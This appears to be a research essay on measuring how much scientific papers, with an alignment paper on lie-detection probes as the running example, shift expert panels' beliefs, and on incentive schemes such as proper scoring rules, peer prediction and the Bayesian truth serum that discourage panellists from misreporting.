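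| Sum of the four | | | 5.4 points | 1.69 bits | 2.75 bits |
| Straight from start to finish | | | 4.6 points | 2.11 bits | 2.75 bits |

For the first experiment, the Wasserstein-2 distance is √(2.2² + 3.4²) = 4.0. On this score the first experiment taught five times as much as the third, but on entropy reduction it taught only 1.6 times as much. Wasserstein-2 depends on the absolute fall in the standard deviation, which was 3.4 points for the first experiment and 0.8 for the third. Entropy and divergence depend on the proportional fall, and the third experiment halved the remaining uncertainty. A campaign manager might prefer Wasserstein-2 because they care about absolute numbers of votes.

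Entropy reduction has a different weakness for quantities, because it doesn't depend on the mean. If a belief starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, moving to a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 gives a Wasserstein-2 distance of 7.1. Moving to a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5 gives 5.8. (A table in Mikhaeil and Green's appendix misprints the working for the second case, but the 5.8 is right.) The entropy reduction is 1 bit in both cases, and would still be 1 bit if the mean had moved to 50.

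All these scores depend heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation of the campaign professionals' beliefs had been 10 points instead of 5, the first lawn-sign experiment's Wasserstein-2 score would have more than doubled, to 8.7, and its divergence would have risen from 1.13 to 1.92 bits, even though the posterior would have been nearly the same. An analyst who picks the prior after reading the results can therefore produce almost any score, which is a good reason to survey people beforehand.

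Wasserstein-2 also depends on the units. Expressing vote shares as fractions instead of percentages would divide every score by 100. Mikhaeil and Green suggest dividing the distance by the prior's standard deviation, so that a result that removes all the uncertainty without moving the mean scores 1. The first lawn-sign experiment then scores 0.8. Mikhaeil and Green still advise against comparing scores across subjects.

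Panellists who fill in bins rarely produce a bell curve, but the calculations are no harder. Suppose a panellist answers a question about the share of uninstructed lies that such probes catch in typical new models:

| Catch rate | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| After | 5% | 15% | 45% | 30% | 5% |

The divergence is the sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) over the bins, which is 0.14 bits. The Wasserstein-2 distance is calculated here with each bin's probability placed at the bin's midpoint. The plan with the smallest average squared distance moves 30% of the probability up one bin, or 20 points, so the score is √(0.3 × 20²), about 11 points.

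The divergence doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are. If a panellist began with 20% in every bin and moved 10 points of probability out of the lowest one, her divergence would be 0.08 bits whether she put it in the next bin or in the highest. The Wasserstein-2 distance would be 6 points for the next bin and 13 for the highest. Wasserstein-2 is the more natural choice for a question about catch rates, because that difference matters there.

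Accuracy gain can also be calculated for quantities. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, show how to grade an expert's spread of credences against later data. They turn the data into a distribution, calculate its divergence from the expert's distribution, and divide by its divergence from a deliberately vague one. A ratio above 1 means that the expert did worse than someone who professed to know almost nothing. In their illustration, the data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an expert with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5 gets a ratio of 0.043. They tried the method on four directors at a financial institution who had forecast average turnover per employee. To score a paper, an organiser could wait for a larger study of the same quantity and calculate how much closer each panellist's posterior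 was to that study's result than her prior was.

### The dispute over valid scores

Economists have a standard for choosing among these formulas. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to somebody who faces some decision. That value is what she now expects from her new choice, minus what she now expects from the choice she would otherwise have made:

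$$v = E_q[\text{payoff of the best choice under } q] - E_q[\text{payoff of the best choice under } p]$$

Both expectations use the posterior *q*. The funder's threshold was 50% for a $600,000 extension worth $1.2 million to her if the hypothesis is true. If the results move her belief in the hypothesis from 49% to 90%, they change her choice and are worth $480,000 to her. If they move it from 51% to 90%, they are worth nothing to her because she would have paid for the extension anyway.

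Few people want a score as jumpy as that one, but Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure, smooth or jumpy, is valid if and only if it meets three conditions. News that leaves a belief unchanged must score zero. The score must never be negative. When someone receives two pieces of news, the expected total score must not depend on the order in which she reads them.

Surprise fails because a coin toss can be surprising without changing anyone's mind about the claim. Entropy reduction fails because it gives Ruth a negative score. The change in percentage points fails because the total depends on the order in which she reads the papers. Suppose Ruth is at 50% on another claim and will read two papers about it. One is weak and will move her to 60% or 40%, and the other will settle the question. If she reads the weak paper first, she moves 10 points. The conclusive paper then moves her an expected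 48 points (from 60%, she has a 60% chance of moving 40 points and a 40% chance of moving 60), for an expected total of 58. If she reads the conclusive paper first, she moves 50 points, and the weak paper then adds nothing.

Squared changes and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both pass this test. In either order, the expected total is 0.25 for squared changes and 1 bit for the divergence. A funder who paid for each percentage point of change in belief would, on average, pay a team more for publishing a preliminary result first than for publishing everything at once.

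Frankel and Kamenica show that every metric has the same problem. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and that a detour never shortens. Their proof is for a finite list of possibilities, which covers any quantity divided into bins. Wasserstein-2 is a metric, so their result rules it out. On a yes-or-no claim coded as 0 or 1, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the change in credence. Ruth's expected total is then 1.01 if she reads the weak paper first and 0.71 if she reads it second. Squaring the distance doesn't help, because it turns the score back into the plain change in credence.

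This leaves infinitely many valid scores, and choosing one amounts to choosing which decisions matter. People differ in how high their credence in a claim must be before they would act on it. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average value of a piece of news is proportional to the squared change in credence. If they are concentrated near 0% and 100%, in a pattern that Frankel and Kamenica give, the average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. That pattern suits a field where some people would act on a 1% chance of disaster and others would deploy a system only if they were 99% sure of it.

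The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a matching result for uncertainty. A measure of uncertainty equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision if it is zero for someone who is certain and never rises on average when news arrives. Entropy meets both conditions, so it is a sound measure of how uncertain someone is, and the trouble comes only from using the fall in entropy to score a single result.

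Mikhaeil and Green tie their score only loosely to decisions and do not discuss Frankel and Kamenica's conditions. They argue mainly that scores need not add up across studies. Lindley wanted the information from two studies taken in turn to equal the information from both together, and his measure is the only one, up to a choice of units, that always meets this requirement. Mikhaeil and Green reply that such a score suits an oracle, who knows the bias of every study and so moves steadily towards the truth. A real community sometimes has to reverse an earlier change in belief, and their score counts the reversal too. The four lawn-sign experiments therefore score a total of 5.4 when taken one at a time and 4.6 when taken together.

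Mikhaeil, Green and Blei (2025) make the case with real literatures in *The Sequential Nature of Science*, updating a community's belief after each study and scoring each change by Wasserstein-2. Their model allows each study an unknown bias, so a result that conflicts with earlier ones can make the community less certain. In a psychology project where many laboratories repeated one experiment, later repetitions changed the community's belief less and less. In the minimum-wage literature, by contrast, a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment on either side of a state border, a design that economists found more credible than earlier ones. An ordinary pooled analysis today gives their study little weight, but Mikhaeil and colleagues find that it was highly influential when it appeared. An alignment paper showing that a popular test of honesty measures something else could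 have the same kind of influence, but entropy reduction would give it a negative score.

The argument against additive scores is weaker against the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because its scores for successive changes in belief don't have to sum to its score for the overall change. If Ruth goes from 20% to 60% and back again, she scores 0.55 bits and then 0.48, although her overall change scores zero. The sums match only on average, for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Frankel and Kamenica note that requiring pieces of news to earn the same total in either order every time would be too strict. The only score that could meet that requirement, without going negative or rewarding news that changes no beliefs, would be zero for everything.

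The scores add up exactly if we calculate them in hindsight, as Knuteson does by weighting each change by what scientists believe now. On his scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, Einstein's papers on general relativity scored 0.2 in 1917 and Eddington's eclipse measurements scored 1.4 in 1919. Using the beliefs of 1919 for both, Einstein's papers score 7.5 and Eddington's measurements 1.4, which add up to the 8.9 for the whole change since 1905. Scored with the final belief, the lawn-sign experiments get 1.45, 0.12, 0.47 and 0.08 bits, which add up, apart from rounding, to the 2.11 bits between start and finish. The second experiment scores higher than it did at the time because it lowered an estimate that was too high.

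The divergence seems the better default for most purposes. It has a clear meaning as expected accuracy, it works on yes-or-no claims, it allows comparisons between subjects, and a team can't expect to raise its total by releasing results in instalments. Wasserstein-2 is a useful addition when several papers estimate the same quantity in the same units, and readers will find "the panel moved by 11 points" easier to understand than "0.14 bits". If the organiser publishes the raw answers, anybody who prefers another score can calculate it.

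### From one person to a panel

The organiser should score each person's change in belief and then average the scores, for the same reason that she records individual answers. If one panellist moves from 10% to 50% and another from 90% to 50%, their average credence stays at 50%, so a score calculated from it is zero. The average of their two divergences is 0.74 bits.

The divergence between two average credences is never larger than the average of the individual divergences, and the two are equal when everyone gives the same answers. Mikhaeil and Green avoid the issue by giving the whole community a single "consensus prior" of beliefs that the relevant researchers can agree on. In a divided field there may be no such beliefs, so the organiser should also calculate each person's Wasserstein-2 distance separately.

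One person can dominate an average of individual scores. Suppose 29 panellists move from 20% to 25%, a divergence of 0.011 bits each, and one moves from 0.1% to 50%, a divergence of 3.98 bits. The average is 0.14 bits, and that one person accounts for 93% of it. She may have changed her mind dramatically, or she may have typed 0.1 when she meant 10, so the organiser should ask her. The organiser should also report the median (0.011 bits) next to the average, along with the average signed change, because a divergence doesn't show whether the panel became more or less confident.

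Adding up scores across questions can count the same learning twice. In the example with five bins, the organiser could have asked for the chance that the catch rate exceeds 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The divergences on those four questions sum to 0.16 bits, compared with 0.14 bits for the whole distribution, because the answer about one threshold partly determines the answer about the next. It is better to convert the thresholds into bins and calculate one score. If two hypothesis questions overlap in a way that is harder to convert into bins, reporting separate scores is safer than adding them up.

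### Testing for excess movement

A panel can score highly because a paper was informative or because its members change their minds too easily. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the right posterior was. It compares two quantities for each change of belief:

$$m = (q-p)^2 \qquad\qquad r = p(1-p) - q(1-q)$$

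Here *m* is the movement and *r* is the reduction in uncertainty, with uncertainty measured by *p*(1 − *p*) instead of entropy. For someone who follows Bayes' rule with a sound prior, *m* and *r* are equal on average. In the rule-breaking example, the panellist's expected movement is 0.28 × 0.229² + 0.72 × 0.089² = 0.020, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.160 to 0.140. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are overreacting to news or giving too little weight to what they already knew. People who become very certain with little movement are probably underreacting or seeing what they expect to see.

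With *n* changes of belief, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar m - \bar r)}{s}$$

where *m̄* and *r̄* are the averages and *s* is the standard deviation of *m* − *r*. If *Z* is above about 2 or below about −2, the panel's behaviour is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. The ratio *m̄*/*r̄* shows the size of the problem, since 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

Augenblick and Rabin applied this to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, updating their answers as news came in. The ratio was 1.20. The same people tended to change their forecasts too much throughout the year, which suggests a lasting habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, with some high-frequency noise removed, had a ratio of only 1.05.

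To use the test on an alignment panel, an organiser needs answers about many papers. Ruth's movement is 0.16 and her uncertainty rises by 0.08, so her excess is 0.24. If one paper surprises all 30 members of a panel as it surprised Ruth, *Z* will be enormous, but the panel may have done nothing wrong. Rational people are sometimes surprised, and all 30 surprises come from the same result, so they amount to one observation. The organiser must also include papers with dull results, because leaving them out would select for movement.

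Omar's excess is zero, and would have been wherever he had moved, because the test can't detect an error in a move that starts at 50%. Questions on which the panel starts at 50% therefore contribute nothing to the test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 19 moves of 40 points or 300 moves of 10 points.

Careless answers look like excess movement. If each answer contains a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the error adds 2*σ*² to the movement and nothing to the reduction in uncertainty. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.020, which in the rule-breaking example would double the expected movement and give a ratio of 2. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a belief near 50%, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain their forecasters' result, which they consider implausible. Errors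 that large may be plausible for people who fill in a form twice, three weeks apart. A control group that reads an unrelated paper gives an estimate of the error, provided that little relevant news comes out between the two forms.

A ratio near 1 may also hide two mistakes that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The psychologists who changed their minds too little after large replications fit that pattern. If alignment researchers do the same, belief-change scores will overrate small exploratory papers and underrate large careful ones. The organiser can check for this by running the test separately on papers with weak evidence and papers with strong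 evidence, as rated by people outside the panel.

### Error bars

A score from 30 people is an estimate of what a larger community learned, and the simplest way to calculate its error bar is from the spread of individual scores. If the average divergence is 0.30 bits and the standard deviation is 0.40, the standard error is 0.40/√30 = 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45 bits. Often many divergences are near zero and a few are large, so a bootstrap is more reliable. The organiser draws 30 panellists at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. She does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

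This interval doesn't correct for careless answers, which push the divergence up because it can't be negative. If people with beliefs near 50% make random errors of 10 points in both surveys, a panel that learned nothing will score about 0.06 bits. Subtracting the control group's average score roughly corrects for this. The bootstrap should then resample both groups each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty in the control group's score.

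Comparing two funding programmes requires wider error bars, because the papers are a sample as well as the people. Augenblick and Rabin had the same problem with their forecasters. One surprising event moves many people at once, and one excitable person moves on many events, so they calculated standard errors that allow for both kinds of clustering. If *N* panellists each read the same *K* papers, the standard error of the overall average is roughly

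$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{paper}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{KN}}$$

where the three *σ*s are the standard deviations between papers, between people, and of whatever variation is left over.

Suppose those are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 bits, and 30 panellists read 12 papers. The standard error is 0.063 bits. Treating the 360 scores as independent would give 0.020, less than a third of the correct value. Doubling the panel to 60 people would lower the standard error only to 0.060, while doubling the number of papers to 24 would lower it to 0.046. Once each panel is large enough to give a usable score, a funder comparing how much her programmes teach the field should therefore spend her survey budget on covering more papers.

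To compare two papers, the organiser should have the same people read both, and should then calculate the difference between each person's two scores. Someone who changes her mind easily will tend to score highly on both papers, and taking the difference removes much of that effect. If the interval around the average difference includes zero, the panel has given the funder no good reason to rank one paper above the other.

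## Strategic misreporting and how to discourage it

All these scores rely on panellists reporting what they believe. When the scores have no consequences, panellists have little reason to lie. Once a funder uses the scores to award money, some panellists will care how a particular paper scores.

### Who gains from a false answer

A friend of the authors wants the paper to score highly, so she has a reason to understate her prior and overstate her posterior. Suppose her credence in the lie-detection hypothesis really goes from 40% to 60%. If she reports this honestly, she contributes a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12 bits. If she reports 10% and then 80%, she contributes 1.97 bits, nearly 17 times as much.

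| | Reports 60% afterwards (true) | Reports 80% afterwards (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 40% before (true) | 0.12 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Reports 10% before (false) | 1.08 bits | 1.97 bits |

A false prior inflates the average more than a false posterior does. On a panel of 30 whose other members all move from 40% to 60%, one friend who lies both times raises the average from 0.12 to 0.18 bits, and three raise it to 0.30. But a friend who doesn't know the result takes a risk by giving a false prior. If the experiment fails, someone who has already claimed 10% can only go lower, and even a drop to 1% contributes only 0.10 bits.

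A rival who wants the paper to score badly does best by giving the same answer before and after seeing the results. She then contributes zero, the lowest possible divergence, which lowers this panel's average by only 0.004 bits. If she instead says the paper cut her credence from 40% to 10%, she contributes 0.33 bits and raises the paper's score. Friends can therefore distort a divergence score much more than rivals can.

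Other people lie for reasons unrelated to the authors. A researcher who has argued in print that probes don't work may report 45% when she believes 60%, because a larger change would look like an admission that she was wrong. Someone who wants to look prescient may also understate how much she learned from the results, or give an extreme forecast beforehand in the hope that people will remember it if it comes true. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study showed little resistance to reporting changed beliefs, but nobody's grant depended on their answers.

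### Proper scoring rules

If a question will resolve, the organiser can make lying expensive. Let *r* be the probability a panellist reports, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier and log scores that measure accuracy can also set her pay (the log score is never positive, so the organiser adds a fixed fee):

$$\text{Brier penalty} = (r-x)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = \begin{cases}\log_2 r & \text{if it happens}\\ \log_2(1-r) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

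Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a panellist expects to do best by reporting her true credence. For the Brier rule the proof takes one line. If her true credence is *p*, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *r* = *p*. A lie therefore raises her expected penalty by the square of the difference between her report and her belief. If she believes 40% and reports 10%, the expected penalty rises by 0.09, from 0.24 to 0.33. Under the log rule, the same lie raises the expected penalty by 0.45 bits. If she reports 0% for something that then happens, the log penalty is infinite, so organisers usually limit how extreme an answer can be.

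Rules that look equally fair can reward lying. If the penalty were the distance between the report *r* and the outcome *x*, a panellist who believed 40% would expect to lose 0.48 by saying so and only 0.40 by reporting 0%. Prizes for the best forecasters also encourage misreporting, because an extreme forecast has a poor average score but a better chance of coming first. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and complains that most experiments pay a bonus only to top scorers, which distorts the incentives the experimenters meant to test. The organiser should therefore pay every panellist according to her own score.

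For a result question, this discourages panellists from misreporting their priors. When the lie-detection paper appears, everyone can see whether the probe caught 60% of the uninstructed lies, so the organiser can score what each panellist said beforehand. The posterior needs no such protection, because an honest reader of the paper will answer 100% or 0%. The belief shift is therefore just the panellist's surprise at the result, which depends only on the prior.

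If the hypothesis question never resolves, the organiser has no *x* to put into the formula. A friend who reports 80% after reading the paper then can't be penalised if she misreported that belief or her prior on the hypothesis.

Asking researchers beforehand how likely the result is can still offer some indirect protection. The probability that the hypothesis and the result are both true can't exceed the probability of the hypothesis alone. So for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the posterior multiplied by the probability she gave the result can't exceed the prior. Someone who reports a prior of 10% and a posterior of 80% must have given the result at most a 12.5% chance. If she thought it was 50% likely, reporting 12.5% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.14. If she reports 50%, her answers contradict each other and the organiser can ask why. She may have a good explanation, since a paper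 contains more than the one result on the form.

One weakness is that the payments are small compared with the grants at stake. If the organiser pays $20 minus $20 times the Brier penalty, a panellist who believes 40% but reports 10% loses $1.80 on average. She may accept that loss to help a friend win a $600,000 grant.

### A sound rule that distorted answers

In theory, the Brier rule makes an honest answer the best one only for people who want the highest average payment. A cautious person might move her answer toward 50% to avoid a very bad score. Economists often address this with the binarized scoring rule, which turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report her true belief, however much she dislikes risk.

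*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, the experimenters told the students the probability that a red urn would be picked rather than a blue one (for example, 8 in 10), picked an urn at random, and asked how likely it was to be red. The correct answer was the probability the students had just read. A student who reported *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue.

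A student who knew that red had an 80% chance, and said so, had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead changed those chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The lie lowered the student's overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raised it by 15 points if the urn was blue.

One group of 60 students saw these winning chances on the screen for every answer they considered. Another 60 knew only that an honest answer gave them the best chance of the prize.

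| | Saw the winning chances | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the true chance was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| False reports that moved toward 50%, same questions | 28.3% | 5.8% |

In a third group, students learned the winning chances gradually from feedback. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two of ten rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning helped a fourth group, but 39.8% of their reports were still false when the true chance was not 50%.

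Answers pulled toward 50% would make papers look less informative. A panellist who moves from 20% to 80% but reports 30% and 70% contributes 0.49 bits instead of 1.20. Danz and colleagues also showed that the distortion can change a study's conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women about their performance. The gap reappeared when participants didn't see the details of the payment rule, but vanished when they did.

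*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the centre. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog post about an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, similarly reports that rules with better theory behind them did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believe.

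These students had no friends who would gain from a lie, so the experiment doesn't show that payment fails to deter deliberate lies. It does suggest that it's better to tell panellists only that honest answers maximise their expected score, which is true, and to give the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who weren't given the details asked for them. Many alignment researchers already know the Brier score, though, so withholding the formula may achieve less with them.

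### Paying people by one another's answers

When no event will settle a question, the organiser can compare panellists' answers. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, two people label a photograph of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species will write only "lynx", because her partner probably won't know which kind it is. Similarly, a panellist who had found a bug in a paper's code would earn more by ignoring it in her answer if nobody else had noticed it.

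Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, is meant to discourage misreporting. The organiser uses each panellist's answer to calculate how likely a randomly chosen colleague is to say "yes", then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the panellist according to how well that forecast matches the colleague's actual answer. If everyone else is honest, the panellist expects to earn most by being honest too. The scheme assumes that all panellists start with the same prior and receive independent clues to the truth, and that the organiser knows both the prior and how reliable the clues are.

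Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested a version of peer prediction on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with rules simple enough to satisfy those assumptions. Players imagined that they had visited the same unknown house on Halloween. In one kind of house 20% of the sweets were M&M's, and in the other kind 70% were. The rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told the organiser which kind it was, truthfully or not. The payment depended on her claim and on that of one other player:

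| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| She claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| She claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If a player has M&M's, there is a 59% chance that the other player has them too. If the other player is honest, the player with M&M's earns an average of $0.92 by telling the truth and $0.67 by lying. A player with gummy bears also does better by telling the truth in that case. But if everybody claims to have M&M's regardless of what they have, everybody gets $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 when everybody is honest.

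Groups of three played 20 rounds and could communicate only by seeing one another's past claims. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of groups settled on honesty. Gao and colleagues then tried a rule that paid very little when everybody made the same claim. This stopped most of that coordination, but no group became consistently honest. Among people who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds told the truth every time.

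The game was an unfavorable test of peer prediction because players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate, and because honesty took no effort, whereas reading a paper carefully does. Payment might help more when people would otherwise guess instead of doing the work. But the problem is general. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the best-paid of the stable patterns of play. According to Lehmann, some newer schemes make honesty pay best, usually by asking each person many questions, but even these can't distinguish a panel that tells the truth from one in which everyone reports the opposite.

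Peer prediction fails when panellists make the same mistake, even if they don't collude. If the whole panel overlooks the same flaw in the lie-detection paper, their answers will agree and the organiser will pay them well. Despite this weakness, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on tasks where people can't provide reliable supervision.

### The Bayesian truth serum

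Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know the panel's prior. Each panellist chooses an answer, such as "yes, the hypothesis is probably true", and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. If she chooses answer *k*, her score is

$$\log_2\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \log_2\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where *x̄* is the share of the panel that chose an answer, *y* is the share she predicted, and *ȳ* is the panel's average prediction (a geometric mean). The first part rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. The second rewards an accurate prediction of the shares.

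Researchers do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the hypothesis convincing expects more colleagues to share her view than a sceptic would expect. She therefore expects the panel as a whole to underestimate how many people share her true answer. The same pattern appeared in the question about Pennsylvania's capital.

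The argument again depends on a common prior and, in its original form, a large panel. Lehmann points out that real respondents often have very different priors. He describes a study that used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% scored well, but those who expected a rise of 26–50% got a negative score, a ranking that no sensible measure of accuracy could produce.

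Experiments seem more favourable at first. In one by Weaver and Prelec, a group asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while a group that had to make the donation gave 44%. For a third group, told that the truth serum would reward honest answers, the figure was 47%. In other experiments, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and paid them a small amount for each one they claimed to recognise. The same message about the truth serum almost eliminated the resulting exaggeration.

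But the experimenters had not explained the scoring formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it tests whether people believe the claim that honesty is the best strategy, and the claim would have the same effect without any scoring. The claim may also be false, since it holds only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions are met. Some members of an alignment panel would be able to check whether it is true.

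A group of friends can raise their scores by misreporting together. Suppose nine of 30 panellists would honestly answer "yes", and everybody correctly predicts 30%. Honest answers then score zero. If six friends of the authors switch from "no" to "yes" and the predictions stay at 30%, the actual share rises to 50%. On the first part of the formula, everyone who said "yes" then gains 0.74 bits, and those who honestly said "no" lose 0.49.

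A later variant, choice-matching, links the unresolvable question to one that will resolve. Panellists say whether they believe the lie-detection hypothesis, then forecast whether the probe will work on a model due out next year. The organiser pays each panellist partly for the accuracy of her own forecast and partly for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about the hypothesis. A believer therefore wants to be grouped with people whose forecasts she trusts, which normally means other believers. This depends on panellists seeing the same connection between the two questions. In a study of Warsaw residents, the questions were about paying for solar panels and for reforestation. In a survey, 54% thought that willingness to pay for one went with willingness to pay for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Friends of the authors could also forecast honestly but lie about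 the hypothesis, losing only whatever the change of group takes off their payment.

### Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides the panel in two and pays members of each half according to how close their half's median answer is to the other half's. If panellists think the other half is trying to find the truth, their best guess at its median will usually be their best guess at the truth. One person can't move a median far, so collusion requires more people than in a scheme that matches pairs.

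Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 online participants each did ten forecasting tasks. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than flat pay. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those under a proper scoring rule, but that difference could easily be chance. Participants took as much time and consulted as many sources under reciprocal scoring as under the proper rule. This is the most encouraging result for any of these schemes, but the participants were predicting the answers of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they had good reason to trust. Two halves of an ordinary panel might trust each other less.

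Reciprocal scoring also discourages panellists from using private knowledge. Suppose one panellist has tried the probe on her own model, seen it fail, and now gives the hypothesis 10%. If she expects the other half to settle on 55%, she helps her group most by pushing its median toward 55%. If everyone in the field has the same mistaken belief, both halves will report it and get full marks.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters answer one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each answer the market closes with some fixed probability, perhaps 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser treats the last forecast as the truth and pays earlier forecasters for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was 40%, someone who says 60% earns 0.23 bits if the last forecast is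 70%, and loses 0.12 if it is 40%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to judge their forecasts.

The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because she has seen more evidence than anyone else. If everybody repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything because nobody has improved on it, which removes the easy profit that Gao's players found. The proof that honesty is a stable pattern assumes that forecasters share a prior, reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Alignment researchers who have all read the same critical blog post don't have independent evidence. If each moves the price a little further because of the post, its effect on the price is counted several times, and scoring against the final price rewards them for this. A large enough bloc of friends could also push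 the price up and keep it there until the market closed.

Tests so far have used a simpler self-resolving market, in which shares pay out at the closing price. In one that Lehmann reviews, traders with play money estimated the proportion of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market did as well as an ordinary one. But so few participants passed a comprehension check that many may not have known which kind of market they were in. In a smaller experiment, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, though traders in both kinds knew little about the outcomes.

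*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) argues that when experts share only probabilities about a difficult scientific hypothesis, the most important information can be lost. Suppose that one of three explanations is true and each starts with a probability of one third. One expert has privately ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first explanation 50%. They could prove the first explanation by combining their evidence. But if they exchange only probabilities, they may wrongly assume that they have ruled out the same explanation, and both stay at 50%. Osipov and Osipov therefore add a chat to a self-resolving market with play money, and argue from theory that traders would profit by sharing their evidence there. A funder could use this to investigate a claim thoroughly, but it would be a poor way to measure what people learned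 from a paper, because the discussion also changes their beliefs.

### A trusted evaluator and a random sample

A funder can pay someone to investigate a few of the questions thoroughly instead of comparing panellists with each other. Proper scoring rules still reward honesty when the funder checks only a random sample of questions, because any answer might be checked. If she checks one question in ten and pays panellists ten times as much for their answers to it, the expected amount a panellist loses by lying is the same as if she checked every question. Lehmann suggests asking about the replicability of ten studies when there is a chance of replicating at least one of them.

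The sample has to be random. Suppose the organiser instead relies on other teams to choose which claims to replicate, and those teams report a clear answer for 50% of true claims but only 10% of false ones. A panellist with 40% credence in a claim would then do best to report 77%, because that is the probability that the claim is true given that she gets paid. Lehmann's extreme example is a forecast of global catastrophe. Forecasters wouldn't expect to benefit from a payment after the catastrophe, so one who cares only about the money should report that the chance is zero.

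A 2019 experiment used a single evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's, and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each. They didn't know which claims she would investigate, so they had a reason to work on all of them. She spent six hours investigating eight claims chosen at random.

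The combined prediction of the 19 forecasters recruited through forecasting and effective altruism circles had an average log score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for assigning a 70% probability to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's initial estimates and the predictions of a group of online crowdworkers both scored about −4, comparable to assigning 5% to an event that happens. The crowdworkers had less information, because nobody had told them who would judge the claims.

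The organisers estimated that asking the 19 forecasters cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand, and yielded about 72% as much information for the same money. But a funder who is already surveying a panel pays extra only for the evaluator's time on the sampled papers.

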